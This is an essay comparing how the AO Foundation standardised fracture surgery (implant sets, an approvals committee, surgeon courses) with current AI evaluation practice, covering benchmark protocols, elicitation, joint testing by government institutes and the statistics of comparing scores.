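# How the AO Foundation spread fracture surgery before trials, and what that suggests for AI evaluators

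## Broken bones before 1958, the founding of the AO, and what AI evaluators do

The AO Foundation is a Swiss nonprofit organisation that develops and teaches surgery for broken bones. Thirteen surgeons founded it in 1958 as the Arbeitsgemeinschaft für Osteosynthesefragen (AO), the association for the study of osteosynthesis. Osteosynthesis, also called internal fixation, is surgery that holds a broken bone together with metal inside the body, such as plates, screws or nails. Most surgeons in 1958 thought this too risky for an ordinary fracture. It is now the standard treatment for most fractures in adults, according to *The impact of the AO Foundation on fracture care* (Joeris, Höglinger and colleagues, 2019), an evaluation that the AO partly paid for.

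The AO changed fracture treatment by setting standards, supplying instruments and training surgeons in many countries before randomised trials had compared its operations with plaster. Such trials provide the strongest kind of evidence because they assign patients to treatments by chance, so researchers can credit a difference in outcome to the treatment. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models are now doing some of the same things as the AO, also on thin evidence.

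### Plaster, traction and the fear of infection

In the early 1950s, surgeons normally treated a broken thigh or shin without operating. This conservative treatment meant plaster, splints or traction, in which cords and weights pull steadily on the leg so that the muscles cannot drag the broken ends past each other.

In *Maurice Edmond Müller*, a book of interviews with the AO's leading founder, Schatzker describes the usual treatment. A patient with a broken thigh bone lay in traction for twelve to sixteen weeks or longer, then wore a plaster cast around the hips and leg, and then a brace that let them gradually put weight on the limb. Treatment almost never ended within six to eight months, and most patients still needed physiotherapy after a year for a stiff knee and wasted muscles. A patient with a broken shin wore a full-leg cast for at least six weeks, then a shorter one, and rarely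 put weight on the leg before the tenth week. The ankle seldom moved normally again. Some legs healed crooked, twisted or short. Doctors called the damage from months without movement "plaster disease".

Hardly anyone measured the results of fracture treatment, so the best figures come from insurers. According to a timeline by the AO Foundation, in 1945 the Swiss accident insurer SUVA was paying lifetime disability pensions to 40 percent of patients who had broken a shin and 70 percent of those who had broken a thigh. The AO had reason to choose figures that made earlier treatment look bad, and these cover only people with SUVA claims, but the rates are still very high.

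Conservative treatment was at its best under its leading figure, Lorenz Böhler, an Austrian surgeon who worked out his system in a military hospital during the First World War and ran an accident hospital in Vienna from 1925. *The Perfect Machine* (Schlich 2009) sets out his rules. The surgeon brought the fragments back into line early and as gently as possible. Plaster, splints or traction then kept the fracture completely and continuously still until it healed, while the patient exercised every joint and muscle that could safely move. Böhler advised strongly against disturbing the wound by operating. Patients with the same fracture lay in the same room, with identical equipment and nurses trained for that one injury, and Böhler photographed and counted the results.

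This was hard to copy. A small flaw in the plaster or traction could let the bone shift and leave lasting damage, while too much immobilisation ruined the joints. Böhler complained that surgeons knew the rules but rarely applied them properly. Insurance figures from 1917 showed that 90.4 percent of Austrian patients with upper-leg fractures never regained their full earning capacity, and Böhler promised to bring this down to between 10 and 15 percent. So the grim results of the 1940s probably reflect both the limits of plaster and traction and the way ordinary hospitals used them. That complicates any claim that surgery did better, because the comparison depends on how well the plaster and traction were done.

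Surgeons avoided operating mainly because of the risk of infection. Unbroken skin keeps bacteria away from a fracture until a surgeon cuts through it. Infected bone is hard to cure, and the patient could lose the leg or die. Bartoníček and Naňka (2026) found, in *The beginnings of internal fixation of fractures in the pre-aseptic period 1797–1870*, that before surgeons learned to keep operations free of germs, almost every attempt to wire or pin a fracture ended in a festering wound. Many of those fractures still healed, but other patients lost the limb or died.

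Antibiotics, which arrived towards the end of the Second World War, reduced the danger, but a second objection remained. *History of internal fixation with plates (part 2)* (2017) notes that early plates held the bone so loosely that the patient often needed a plaster cast as well. Such patients faced both the risks of surgery and the stiffness caused by plaster. Surgeons made an exception for hip fractures in old people, because months in bed killed so many of them that operating was the better choice. As late as 1961 the British surgeon John Charnley, in a standard textbook, accepted that only internal fixation could hold a fractured joint in place, but still could not recommend the methods then available.

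### From Brussels to Biel

A few surgeons had operated on fractures for decades. Albin Lambotte of Antwerp coined the word osteosynthesis in 1904, and Bartoníček and Naňka credit him with laying the foundations of the modern method. According to *A Concert between Biology and Biomechanics*, Robert Danis, a general surgeon in Brussels, was the first to see the value of pressing the broken ends firmly together, which he did with a special plate. Around the start of the Second World War, Gerhard Küntscher in Germany introduced a long metal nail that ran down the hollow centre of the bone. None of the three made operating the normal treatment.

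On 1 March 1950 Maurice Müller, a 31-year-old Swiss surgeon, spent a day with Danis and was impressed by two patients. One had had a forearm fracture that refused to heal. Danis had compressed it with plates, without a bone graft or plaster, and the forearm had healed with almost its full range of movement. The other had a broken thigh bone held by two plates and was walking with a cane about two weeks after the operation. Müller already suspected that immobilisation caused much of the stiffness that followed fractures, and Danis's method offered a way to avoid immobilisation.

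Soon afterwards Müller took a post in Fribourg, where the chief surgeon had little interest in fractures and let Müller handle them. Müller ordered Danis's plates and screws and operated on seventy-five broken shins in fourteen months. Müller rated seventy-two results excellent and blamed the three failures on the surgeon's mistakes rather than the method. Müller conceded that follow-up was short, and nobody else judged the outcomes. The leg still went into a cast once the joints moved freely and the swelling had gone.

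Müller then operated as a visitor in hospitals around Switzerland and gathered a circle of colleagues. In 1956 five of them came to Zürich for three days of lectures and demonstrations. That same year Müller visited Böhler's hospital in Vienna and was impressed by its organisation, but not by its surgery. The idea that followed was to create one system for operations, with common rules and careful records, as Böhler had done for plaster.

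Another ally was Martin Allgöwer, chief surgeon in the Alpine town of Chur, whose wards filled with skiing fractures every winter. Müller and Allgöwer invited the circle to meet in Chur from 15 to 17 March 1958. The surgeons practised with the equipment then available, found much of it mismatched or worn, and asked Müller to design a new set. They also agreed to form an association. Allgöwer, who had done laboratory research and understood academic politics, insisted on calling it an association for the *study* of internal fixation, and Müller later thought this small change had mattered a great deal.

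The thirteen founders formally established the AO on 6 November 1958 at the Hotel Elite in Biel, Müller's home town, the day before a meeting of the Swiss Surgical Society. Besides Müller and Allgöwer, the central figures were Hans Willenegger, Robert Schneider and Walter Bandi. Several founders were chiefs of small district hospitals, which, as Schatzker remarks, left them free to adopt whatever treatment they liked. One founder was vice-president of the Swiss Surgical Society.

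Much of this story rests on what Müller remembered more than forty years later and told a former student and admirer. Schatzker acknowledges that others will have their own versions. The dates and the membership are reliable enough, but Müller's claim to have organised everything alone is less certain.

### Four principles and four activities

The AO's founders published their principles of treatment in a manual in 1963. AO Foundation's *Davos* (2025) still lists four:

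1. Restore the anatomy. The surgeon puts the pieces of bone back where they were.
2. Fix them stably. Plates, screws or nails hold the pieces firmly enough for the bone to heal.
3. Preserve the blood supply. Bone is living tissue, and a fragment that has lost its blood vessels cannot heal, so the surgeon must handle the bone and the flesh around it gently.
4. Move early. The patient starts to use the joints and muscles soon after the operation.

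Müller had worked out the reasoning behind the principles by 1957. A limb works normally only if it has its normal shape. Restoring that shape exactly means opening the fracture, and keeping it means using metal. If the metal holds the pieces completely still, which Müller achieved by compressing them, the bone heals and the pain goes. Without pain the patient can move, and movement prevents the stiffness and wasting. *The haematoma and its role in bone healing* (Schell, Duda and colleagues, 2017) gives an older wording in which the last principle is to avoid "fracture disease", much the same harm that others blamed on plaster.

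Most of these links were testable claims about biology and mechanics, but few people had tested them by 1958. Two of the principles also conflict, because a surgeon has to see the fragments to fit them together exactly, and exposing the bone can damage the vessels that feed it.

The founders needed more than good principles to make fracture surgery routine in other hospitals. In 1959 they defined four activities, which AO Foundation's *60 years AO Technical Commission* calls pillars: instrumentation, research, documentation and teaching. Instrumentation meant a single matched set of implants and tools, so that every screw fitted its plate. For research, the AO opened a laboratory in a former tuberculosis institute in Davos in June 1959. For documentation, members had to record every internal fixation they performed and report how the patient was doing at four and twelve months, a practice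 that owed much to Böhler. Teaching began with a course for surgeons in Davos in December 1960.

The founders planned for the four activities to support one another. Surgeons who had learned the method on the standard tools would produce comparable cases, and those cases and the laboratory's work would guide changes to the tools and the teaching.

### What AI evaluators do

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves or how safe it is. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a search tool, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or the page where people type.

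A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. To test programming skill, for example, evaluators might collect 200 faults from real software projects, each with an automatic check that passes only when the fault is gone. They give a model the faulty code and a description of the problem, let it work, and run the check. A model that repairs 130 of the 200 faults scores 65 percent. A second model that repairs 150 of the same faults scores 75 percent and looks better.

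If the second model had three attempts at each fault and the first had only one, the ten-point gap may come from the extra attempts. To rule this out, testers need an evaluation protocol, a written procedure that sets the tasks, the instructions to the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. They also need some skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A clumsy instruction can make a capable model fail, and testers who stop there will report a weakness the model does not have.

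The companies that build AI models test them during development and before release. Independent organisations, some of them nonprofits, also test them. A person or organisation that tests an AI system it did not build is usually called a third-party evaluator. Several governments have set up public institutes to do this testing. Their international network dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

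In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, written mainly for third-party evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a notice from the British member, AISI, outlines the guidance. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they choose a benchmark, keep the model's settings and the scoring comparable between tests, improve their elicitation over repeated rounds, and keep proper logs. This advice is elementary, but the institutes evidently thought that evaluators still needed it in writing. Individual members are still publishing essays on basic questions such as how to test a whole system and how much of a test to make public.

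Evaluation results affect real decisions. A developer may hold back a model, or add safeguards to it, because it scored too well on a test of breaking into computers. A hospital or bank may choose one product over another because of its benchmark score. Governments want to know which models need closer attention. The French institute in the network advises evaluators with little time or money to start by identifying the decision, who will make it, and which results would change it. A dangerous model may be released because its score was too low, or an unreliable one used where people depend on it because its score was too high.

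The AO wrote its manual five years after its founding, and the government network finished its first guidance two years after the network was founded. Neither could wait for proof of which procedures were best, since patients kept breaking their legs and companies keep releasing models. But when a standard spreads early, its mistakes spread too, and people trained in it may be slow to give it up. In the AO's case the trials eventually came, so we can check which parts of its system held up. AI evaluators are still near the beginning, and have to decide how to set standards and train people while they have little evidence.

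## A matched set of implants, and shared tools for testing AI models

In the 1950s, operating rooms commonly held plates and screws from several makers. Some were made of different metals, and some screws did not fit the plates. Müller told Schatzker that nothing was standardised. Before 1958, Müller himself was using products from about six manufacturers.

A screw holds a plate down with its head while its thread grips the bone. If the head sits crooked in the hole, it presses unevenly and the plate can work loose. Different metals can also corrode if they touch in the body's salty fluid. According to the AO Foundation's *The history of the AO Instrumentarium*, the set that the founders had asked Müller to design had to be easy to handle, use consistent materials and fit together throughout.

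### The screw, the plate and the boxes

Müller began with the screw. On 7 April 1958, three weeks after the meeting in Chur, he took his drawings to Robert Mathys, who ran a small business making parts for the watch industry and knew a lot about screws.

The new screw was 4.5 millimetres across and meant for cortical bone, the hard outer wall of a long bone. Its rounded head had a six-sided recess that matched the tip of the screwdriver, so the surgeon could turn the screw hard without the screwdriver slipping. The thread had a large surface and stuck out from the shaft at close to a right angle, because Müller wanted the screw to resist being pulled out of the bone. A screw that presses a plate against bone is under constant pull, so this mattered more than it would for a screw that only keeps two things in place.

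The screw also needed a thread already cut in the bone. Many screws cut their own thread as they go in, but Müller thought their blunt edges damaged the bone. In his method, the surgeon drilled a hole, cut the thread with a tool called a tap, and then put in the screw. This was more accurate but added a step, and the drill, tap, screw and screwdriver all had to match.

The next additions were straight plates with round holes and a tension device that pressed the broken ends of the bone together. The surgeon screws the plate to one piece of bone, then screws the device to the other piece, beyond the far end of the plate, and hooks it onto the plate. Tightening the device pulls the plate and the first piece of bone towards it until the broken ends press hard against each other. The surgeon then puts the remaining screws through the plate and removes the device. Müller showed this compression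 plate to the other members in March 1959.

He also made many smaller changes. He gave the retractors, which hold flesh out of the way, narrower tips so that they stripped less tissue from the bone, and he adapted a power drill because a hand drill wobbled. He made his version of Küntscher's nail from a closed tube. Surgeons had often struggled to remove the original because they had to catch a hook in an oval hole near its top. Schneider later suggested cutting a thread inside the top of the AO nail so that the tool for inserting and removing it could screw in firmly. One of the thinner plates was first made from defective nails.

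By the first Davos course in December 1960, Mathys had made at least twenty complete sets. Müller remembered each set as five boxes, colour-coded by use. *AO TC*, a timeline of the AO's approvals committee, lists twenty sets of six boxes under 1963. Both counts may be right, because the AO kept adding boxes for other kinds of fracture. Only surgeons who had attended an AO course could buy a set.

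The boxes made work easier for the nurses who prepared the instruments. They also gave written instructions a fixed meaning, because the 4.5 millimetre tap named in a manual was the same tool in every hospital that had the set. The German surgeon Heinrich Bürkle de la Camp had criticised internal fixation at a congress in 1958, but as guest of honour at the Davos course in 1963, he conceded that the AO's equipment was technically better than anything before it. His concession left open whether patients did better with these tools than in plaster.

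Other companies later sold screws and plates of the AO type, and the old problem returned in a subtler form. *The “Mixing” of Implant Systems* (2018), which its journal had received in 1990, warned against putting one company's screw through another company's plate, even when both used steel that met the same international standard. Makers also differed in design, dimensions, tolerances (how far a part may stray from its stated size), manufacture, quality checks and prescribed technique, so such a combination could break or fail inside the patient.

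The article cites a 1988 report of unacceptable variation in the core diameter of some AO-type screws. The core is the solid shaft inside the thread, and the surgeon drills a hole to match it. A core too thick for the hole jams or cracks the bone, and one too thin snaps more easily. Some of the article's other information came privately from R. Mathys junior, and the advice to buy everything from one source suited the AO's manufacturers, but the engineering argument still seems sound.

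### The committee that controlled the catalogue

Changing one part of a matched set alone can stop the parts from working together. Müller saw this danger early. Most manufacturers he had dealt with wanted to sell a new instrument long before he had finished testing it, so in 1958 he made Mathys promise not to sell untested designs. Mathys agreed, although it cost him money.

In November 1961 the AO made this private promise a rule by setting up the AO Technical Commission. Its first meeting, on 16 December, included Müller as chairman, Allgöwer, Schneider, Mathys, a second manufacturer named Fritz Straumann with two of his employees, and Müller's wife, who had been sending out orders from home. The commission met several times a year and decided by majority vote, and its decisions bound surgeons and manufacturers. Neither Mathys nor Straumann could sell anything for AO operations without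 its approval.

The commission also controlled the catalogues of Synthes, the AO's brand, and made sure that the products on sale were identical to those in the AO's textbooks. Surgeons could order the exact plate shown in the textbook, and manufacturers could not add products that nobody was teaching. But most of the people voting had designed the products, so the commission was better placed to keep the set consistent than to judge its worth impartially.

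The dynamic compression plate is a good example of how a new product gained acceptance. The older plate needed the tension device, which extended beyond the end of the plate and so required a longer incision. The new plate had oval holes with a sloping side. When the surgeon drove in a screw near the high end of the slope, its head slid down and moved the bone towards the fracture, so tightening an ordinary screw pressed the broken ends together.

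The AO released it in stages:

1. Researchers tried the device in tissue culture and in animals.
2. Surgeons in selected hospitals used it on patients.
3. In 1970 the AO offered it to all its members and to surgeons who regularly came to its conferences.
4. In 1971 a set of these plates joined the standard range.

If the plate had a serious fault, it would probably have shown up while few patients had one. The surgeons who got it first were also the most likely to use it properly and report trouble.

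The AO produced the plate in both steel and titanium, partly so that surgeons could tell the effects of the new metal from those of the new shape. If it had replaced a round-holed steel plate with an oval-holed titanium one and patients had done better, nobody would have known which change was responsible. With both versions available, surgeons could compare the old steel plate with the new steel one. This was careful by the standards of the time, but none of the four stages included a randomised trial.

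### What AI evaluators share

An AI evaluation also has parts that need to fit together: the tasks, the instructions to the model, the software that sends them, the software that extracts the answer from the model's output, and the scoring rule. If the extraction software looks for a number on the last line, but the model gives the right number and then adds a closing sentence, the evaluation marks a correct answer wrong.

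Evaluators who write all this software from scratch will make their own mistakes in it. The British institute therefore released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software that anyone can use and alter, as *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes. Singapore has a similar tool called Moonshot. Both tools send tasks to the model, handle errors, record what happened and include many public benchmarks. They also let an evaluator swap one part, such as the model or the scoring rule, without changing the rest.

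Evaluators have begun to write guidance on which tests to run and how to run them fairly, which software alone does not provide. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing and running benchmarks that software scores automatically, and on analysing and reporting the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on the draft, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The guidance is voluntary.

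In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. To illustrate its advice, suppose a hospital wants to choose between two models that answer doctors' questions about drug interactions, and it hires a third-party evaluator.

The evaluator first writes down the objective, which is to help the hospital choose a product. Finding out whether a model could help a criminal make poison would require a different test, even though both tests are about chemistry.

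Then the evaluator defines the construct, meaning the particular ability to be measured, such as spotting the danger when a question mentions two drugs that a patient should not take together. The definition should also state what it leaves out, such as advice on doses. The evaluator next checks construct validity, which is whether the test measures that ability. A public benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions may be a poor guide, because doctors do not give the model four answers to choose from. The evaluator should read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the models saw them during training, since that can raise scores.

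The network's guidance for the evaluation protocol is that the same graders should always score both models, using the same criteria. The instructions given to the models may differ if the aim is to see each model's best performance, because wording that suits one model can work badly for another. If the hospital plans to use one fixed set of instructions for whichever model it buys, the evaluator should use that set for both.

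Elicitation brings a temptation to cheat by accident. An evaluator who keeps rewording the instructions until the score rises may end up with instructions that suit only those questions. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three groups that do not overlap:

- two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves;
- about 70 to 80 percent for trying out instructions and settings;
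- about 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which the evaluator leaves alone until the end.

With 300 questions, that might mean five, 225 and 70. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use most of them for tuning. The network warns that using the same questions for tuning and for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes.

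The evaluator should run each question several times, because a model can answer differently each time. The evaluator must also decide how to combine these attempts, since a model that gets a question right once in five tries does well if one success is enough and badly if the score is an average. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. The evaluator should keep full records, including the model's version, the company running it, the settings, and everything the model and the grader wrote.

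Most of this is good general advice, but the document covers a small part of the field. It is about running existing tests, so it does not explain how to build new ones or how to interpret the results. It also leaves out several kinds of evaluation that matter a great deal for safety:

- agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser;
- safeguards, meaning whether people can get round the protections a company has put on its model;
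- propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do;
- human uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it.

Some of this is on the way. After the Seoul meeting, AISI announced that the network would turn to further guidance, particularly on agents. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which offers organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of one test for everyone, which would be closer to the AO's single set.

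AI evaluators have nothing like the AO Technical Commission. No committee can stop a company from publishing a score from a badly designed test, or require testing software to match the written guidance. A benchmark's tasks, scoring code and instructions can all change separately, and two teams may use the same name for slightly different tests.

### When several institutes run the same test

The network's members have tested the same models together to find out how much this matters. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports on the first attempt, in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download.

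One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. But Singapore measured a score of 89.9 percent, while Britain measured 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the answers and to limits on how much the model could write. After Singapore corrected for both, its score rose to 96.2 percent.

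A reading-comprehension test, SQuAD2.0, showed a larger spread for a different reason. The three institutes deliberately wrote different instructions:

| Institute | Examples shown | Reasoning step by step | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | none | no | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | four | no | basic | 77.5 |
| United States | none | yes | detailed | 82.7 |

The score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The model scored more than nine points higher for the Americans than for the British because the Americans had put more work into elicitation, not because anyone had made a mistake. Someone who saw only two of these numbers, with different model names attached, would conclude that one model was clearly better.

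Like surgeons using the new plate, the institutes also had to tell the effect of one change from the effect of another. In the cybersecurity part of a larger exercise in 2025, the network did this in much the same way as the surgeons. Institutes from Britain, the European Union and Australia first ran two models with the same settings, then each changed one setting at a time and kept the others fixed. The tests were puzzles in which an agent has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text.

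In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of benchmark mattered most and that most other changes had little effect. Changing the instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of the agents' tools, partly because the agents worked around the loss. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results and barely affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

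These results may not carry over to stronger models, but they show where evaluators can and cannot save effort. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, recommends trying different settings on a few typical tasks before the full test. It attributes the temperature effect to one model and the full report attributes it to the other, a small example of why the network wants careful records.

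The agents also failed for reasons that had little to do with their ability. On 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, they had run into faults in the test environment, such as missing files. A stronger agent might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understated the models' ability. Luck also affected the results. Each agent had ten attempts at every puzzle, and on the easier benchmark one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others, so its score would depend heavily on whether one success was enough to count a puzzle as solved.

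A separate part of the exercise looked at fraud and leaks of private information, and tested AI models as graders. The two grading models disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 percent of the time, and were usually more lenient. The network's later advice to check automatic grades against human ones draws on this experience.

Sharing tools has not meant that every institute can run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked at who did what in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from labelling answers in the early work to designing tasks about fraud in 2025, but there is no record of it running a model. Any surgeon who owned a set of the AO's boxes could carry out the whole operation, but an evaluator with free software still needs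 computing power, access to the model and money to keep going.

### Telling luck from a difference in set-up

When two evaluators get different scores for the same model, they first need to know whether the gap is large enough to investigate. In an invented example, two evaluators each draw 200 tasks at random from the same large pool and give them to the same model. The model passes 120 tasks (60 percent) with the first evaluator and 144 (72 percent) with the second.

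Some difference is bound to appear, because one evaluator may have drawn easier tasks. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies through this kind of luck. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1−p)/n):

- first evaluator: √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points;
- second evaluator: √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points;
- the difference between them: √(0.035² + 0.032²) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

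A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the difference is 12 points, give or take 9. The plausible range runs from about 3 to 21 points, which excludes zero. If the two evaluators were doing the same thing, a gap of 12 points or more would occur by chance only about once in ninety tries.

The likely cause is therefore something in the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring or the version of the model. The evaluators can find out which by running one evaluator's set-up on the other's 200 tasks and then changing one thing at a time, or by reading each other's records, as the institutes did with the mathematics test.

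Smaller tests give much weaker evidence. With 50 tasks each, the same two pass rates would differ by 12 points, give or take 18, so luck could easily explain the difference. The hospital's evaluator kept most of the questions for tuning, which left only 70 for the final score, so a score of 70 percent would have a margin of about 11 points either way. NIST has tried a more complex statistical method on results from 22 models, and in many cases it measures the uncertainty more precisely, but the simple formula is enough to catch the worst mistakes.

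*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) shows this formula in practice. It describes a test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes of whether agents mishandle private information during ordinary office work. In one scenario, an agent has to send meeting notes to people outside the company without revealing that the company is considering suing them. The institutes used the same scenarios, scoring criteria and AI grader, and tested the same three models, but each built its own software to run the test.

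On the six scenarios Singapore wrote, a model labelled B completed 35 of 60 runs fully correctly (58.3 percent) in Singapore's version and 21 of 60 (35.0 percent) in Korea's. By the formula above, the difference is 23 points, give or take 17.

This was the largest of six such gaps in the study, and the other five ranged from about 1 point to 15. Across six comparisons, the odds of at least one gap this large arising by chance rise to about one in twenty. They are probably lower, because both institutes ran the same six scenarios, so neither could have had an easier set. The set-up is therefore the more likely explanation, though the case for it is weaker than the single comparison suggests.

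Several differences could have caused it. Singapore's agent talked directly to a simulated user, while Korea's had to call the user as if it were a tool. The two versions also set different limits on how long an agent could work, and Korea connected some tools to live services where Singapore used imitations. On these scenarios, Model B had the most fully correct runs of the three models in Singapore and the fewest in Korea, so a company choosing a model on that measure would have picked a different one depending on whose results it read. Shared scenarios and a shared grader were not enough, just as a shared grade of steel had not been enough for plates and screws.

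The AO dealt with such a problem by allowing only one set. Evaluators have a reason to be more cautious, because two independent versions of a test can show which findings depend on the software. Model B met every safety criterion that applied in Singapore's runs of these scenarios, and 273 of 274 in Korea's. That result is much easier to trust because two teams got it with different tools. If both had used software with the same hidden fault, their scores might have agreed and still been wrong. For an important decision, it is probably worth agreeing on the tasks and scoring, then paying a second team to build the rest separately.

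## Surgeon courses, and how AI evaluators are trained

A good implant can fail because nobody teaches surgeons to use it. When American prisoners of war who had received Küntscher's nail came home from the Second World War, doctors saw that it had spared them traction and plaster. Some American surgeons designed their own nails. But according to Schatzker, hardly anyone taught operating technique then, so other surgeons could not repeat the good results. Failures became common and the method fell out of use. Müller wanted surgeons to practise the AO's operations before they tried them on patients.

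### Davos, December 1960

The AO's first course opened on 10 December 1960 at its laboratory in Davos. Müller had planned for 25 surgeons. According to the AO Foundation's timeline, 69 attended. Müller remembered more than 80, but he may have included his own staff, who attended the lectures free of charge.

The lectures took the surgeons through the AO's principles and matched each kind of break to an implant:

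| Break | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Twisted, or long and slanting | Lag screws |
| Slanting but short, with room for one lag screw | One lag screw, protected by a plate |
| Straight across, in the arm | Compression plate |
| Straight across, in the leg | Nail, which is stronger and lets the patient put weight on the leg sooner |

The surgeons then did four exercises on human bones preserved in formalin, using the same screws and plates they would later put into patients.

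A lag screw pulls two pieces of bone together, and it is easy to get wrong. The surgeon drills a hole through the nearer piece as wide as the screw, so that the thread slides through without gripping. In the farther piece, the surgeon drills a narrower hole and cuts a thread in it with a tap. Turning the screw then pulls the farther piece towards the screw's head and closes the break. If the surgeon drills a narrow hole through both pieces, the thread grips both, and any gap between them stays open however hard the surgeon turns the screw. Explaining this takes a minute, but learning to do it reliably with a power drill on a curved, slippery bone takes longer.

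The instructors were almost beginners. Müller had taken over a clinic in St Gallen on 15 November, and his new staff had no idea how the AO operated. He gave each of his five assistants one method to learn and teach, and had his two senior residents walk around and supervise. Müller reserved his few new instruments for training, so the assistants had hardly used them on patients. By his account they became "world experts" on their exercises within a month, and taught surgeons much older than themselves.

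Müller was proud of this, and it suggests that beginners can quickly learn one narrow procedure well enough to demonstrate it. But preserved bone does not bleed, swell or become infected. The surgeons could not practise protecting the blood supply while opening a living leg, and heard about that only in lectures.

### The rule about buying a set

Surgeons at the first course wanted to buy the instruments, but Mathys had made only enough for the exercises. Completing the course gave them the right to buy a set later. Until 1963, the AO supplied only course graduates and a few clinics close to the group.

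The rule drew criticism before the course began. On 24 November 1960 the Swiss Surgical Society held a special meeting in Bern, where three speakers attacked the AO's methods in front of about 400 surgeons. The AO had just announced the course and said that the instruments would not be for sale there. Its critics called this unprofessional, saying the AO was withholding what doctors needed to care for patients.

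The objection was fair, because if the AO's operations were as good as its founders believed, patients elsewhere were missing out. Müller answered that untrained surgeons did harm. He said many general surgeons began operating on fractures in the early 1960s without knowing what they were doing, and that he had to deal with the results, including a whole floor of infected patients in St Gallen.

So untrained surgeons could still operate with older plates and screws from other makers, but the rule ensured that the first buyers of AO sets had each handled the instruments under supervision at least once. The rule probably also protected the AO's reputation, because fewer of the early disasters involved its equipment. However, Müller had a strong incentive to blame outsiders for infections, and he gave no figures comparing trained surgeons with untrained ones.

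The rule also brought customers to one maker's products, which gave the AO a financial interest in its own courses. Neither Müller nor the AO's timeline mentions an examination, so a surgeon who attended could apparently buy the set even after doing all four exercises badly.

### What a manual cannot teach

A surgeon can read in a manual that a screw should be tightened firmly, but can't learn from it exactly how firmly, and one turn too many strips the thread out of the bone. Skill that people have but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. People mostly pick it up by trying the task beside someone who can already do it and who tells them when to stop.

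A short course allows only a little of this, so visits and fellowships mattered too. Müller recalled that in 1961 he always had at least five visitors looking over his shoulder in St Gallen. Schatzker's career shows what a longer stay could do. In 1965, as a trainee surgeon in Toronto, he interpreted for Müller for a week and decided to study with him. Schatzker's professor, who had seen two supposed surgical miracles fail completely, told him to go and "get it out of your system". In Switzerland in 1967, Schatzker worked with Müller every day and translated the AO's manual into English. He spent much of his career working with Müller and later became president of the AO.

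The professor in Toronto had a point, though he picked the wrong example. Fellowships like this pass on loyalty as well as skill, and a surgeon who has spent months with an admired teacher may be slower than others to notice that the teacher is wrong.

The AO still relies on personal teaching. AO Foundation's *Trauma courses and events* lists long-term fellowships in North America, as well as preceptorships, in which a surgeon learns from an experienced colleague. The AO's courses depend on nearly 14,000 volunteer surgeons a year worldwide. Good surgeons can be poor teachers, so the AO trains them to teach. *The AO foundation Faculty Education Program* describes a programme, including five weeks of online learning, that surgeons must complete before they teach at regional or international courses.

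Some skills that look tacit have simply not been written down. OrthoEvidence's *Trauma simulation training* (2019) summarises how researchers in London tested this with an operation to nail a broken thigh bone. Three experts separately listed the steps, the decisions and the likely errors with their solutions, and kept only what all three agreed on. The researchers then randomly assigned 22 medical students to this material or a standard manual, and the students with the experts' list did better. The trial was small and used a simulator, but it suggests that part of an expert's advantage is a set of decisions that nobody has written down.

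### Whether the courses taught anything

For a long time the AO knew little about what surgeons learned on its courses. From 2003 it used a structured system to ask participants how relevant a course was and how well the teachers had done. Ghidinelli, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and Implementing a Harmonized Evaluation and Assessment System for Educational Events*, admit that the system covered only a small share of courses and that the AO did not make full use of the answers.

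The AO introduced the replacement in 2016 and was using it at more than 70 percent of its fracture courses by 2019. Participants rate their own ability in each skill before and after the course, and name one to three things they intend to change in their practice. Course organisers can add two multiple-choice questions per skill, or a questionnaire three months later asking whether the changes happened. The later questionnaire still relies on what surgeons report about themselves.

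The standard version therefore cannot show whether a surgeon has become more skilful or only more confident. A course that raises confidence without improving skill could be worse than no course.

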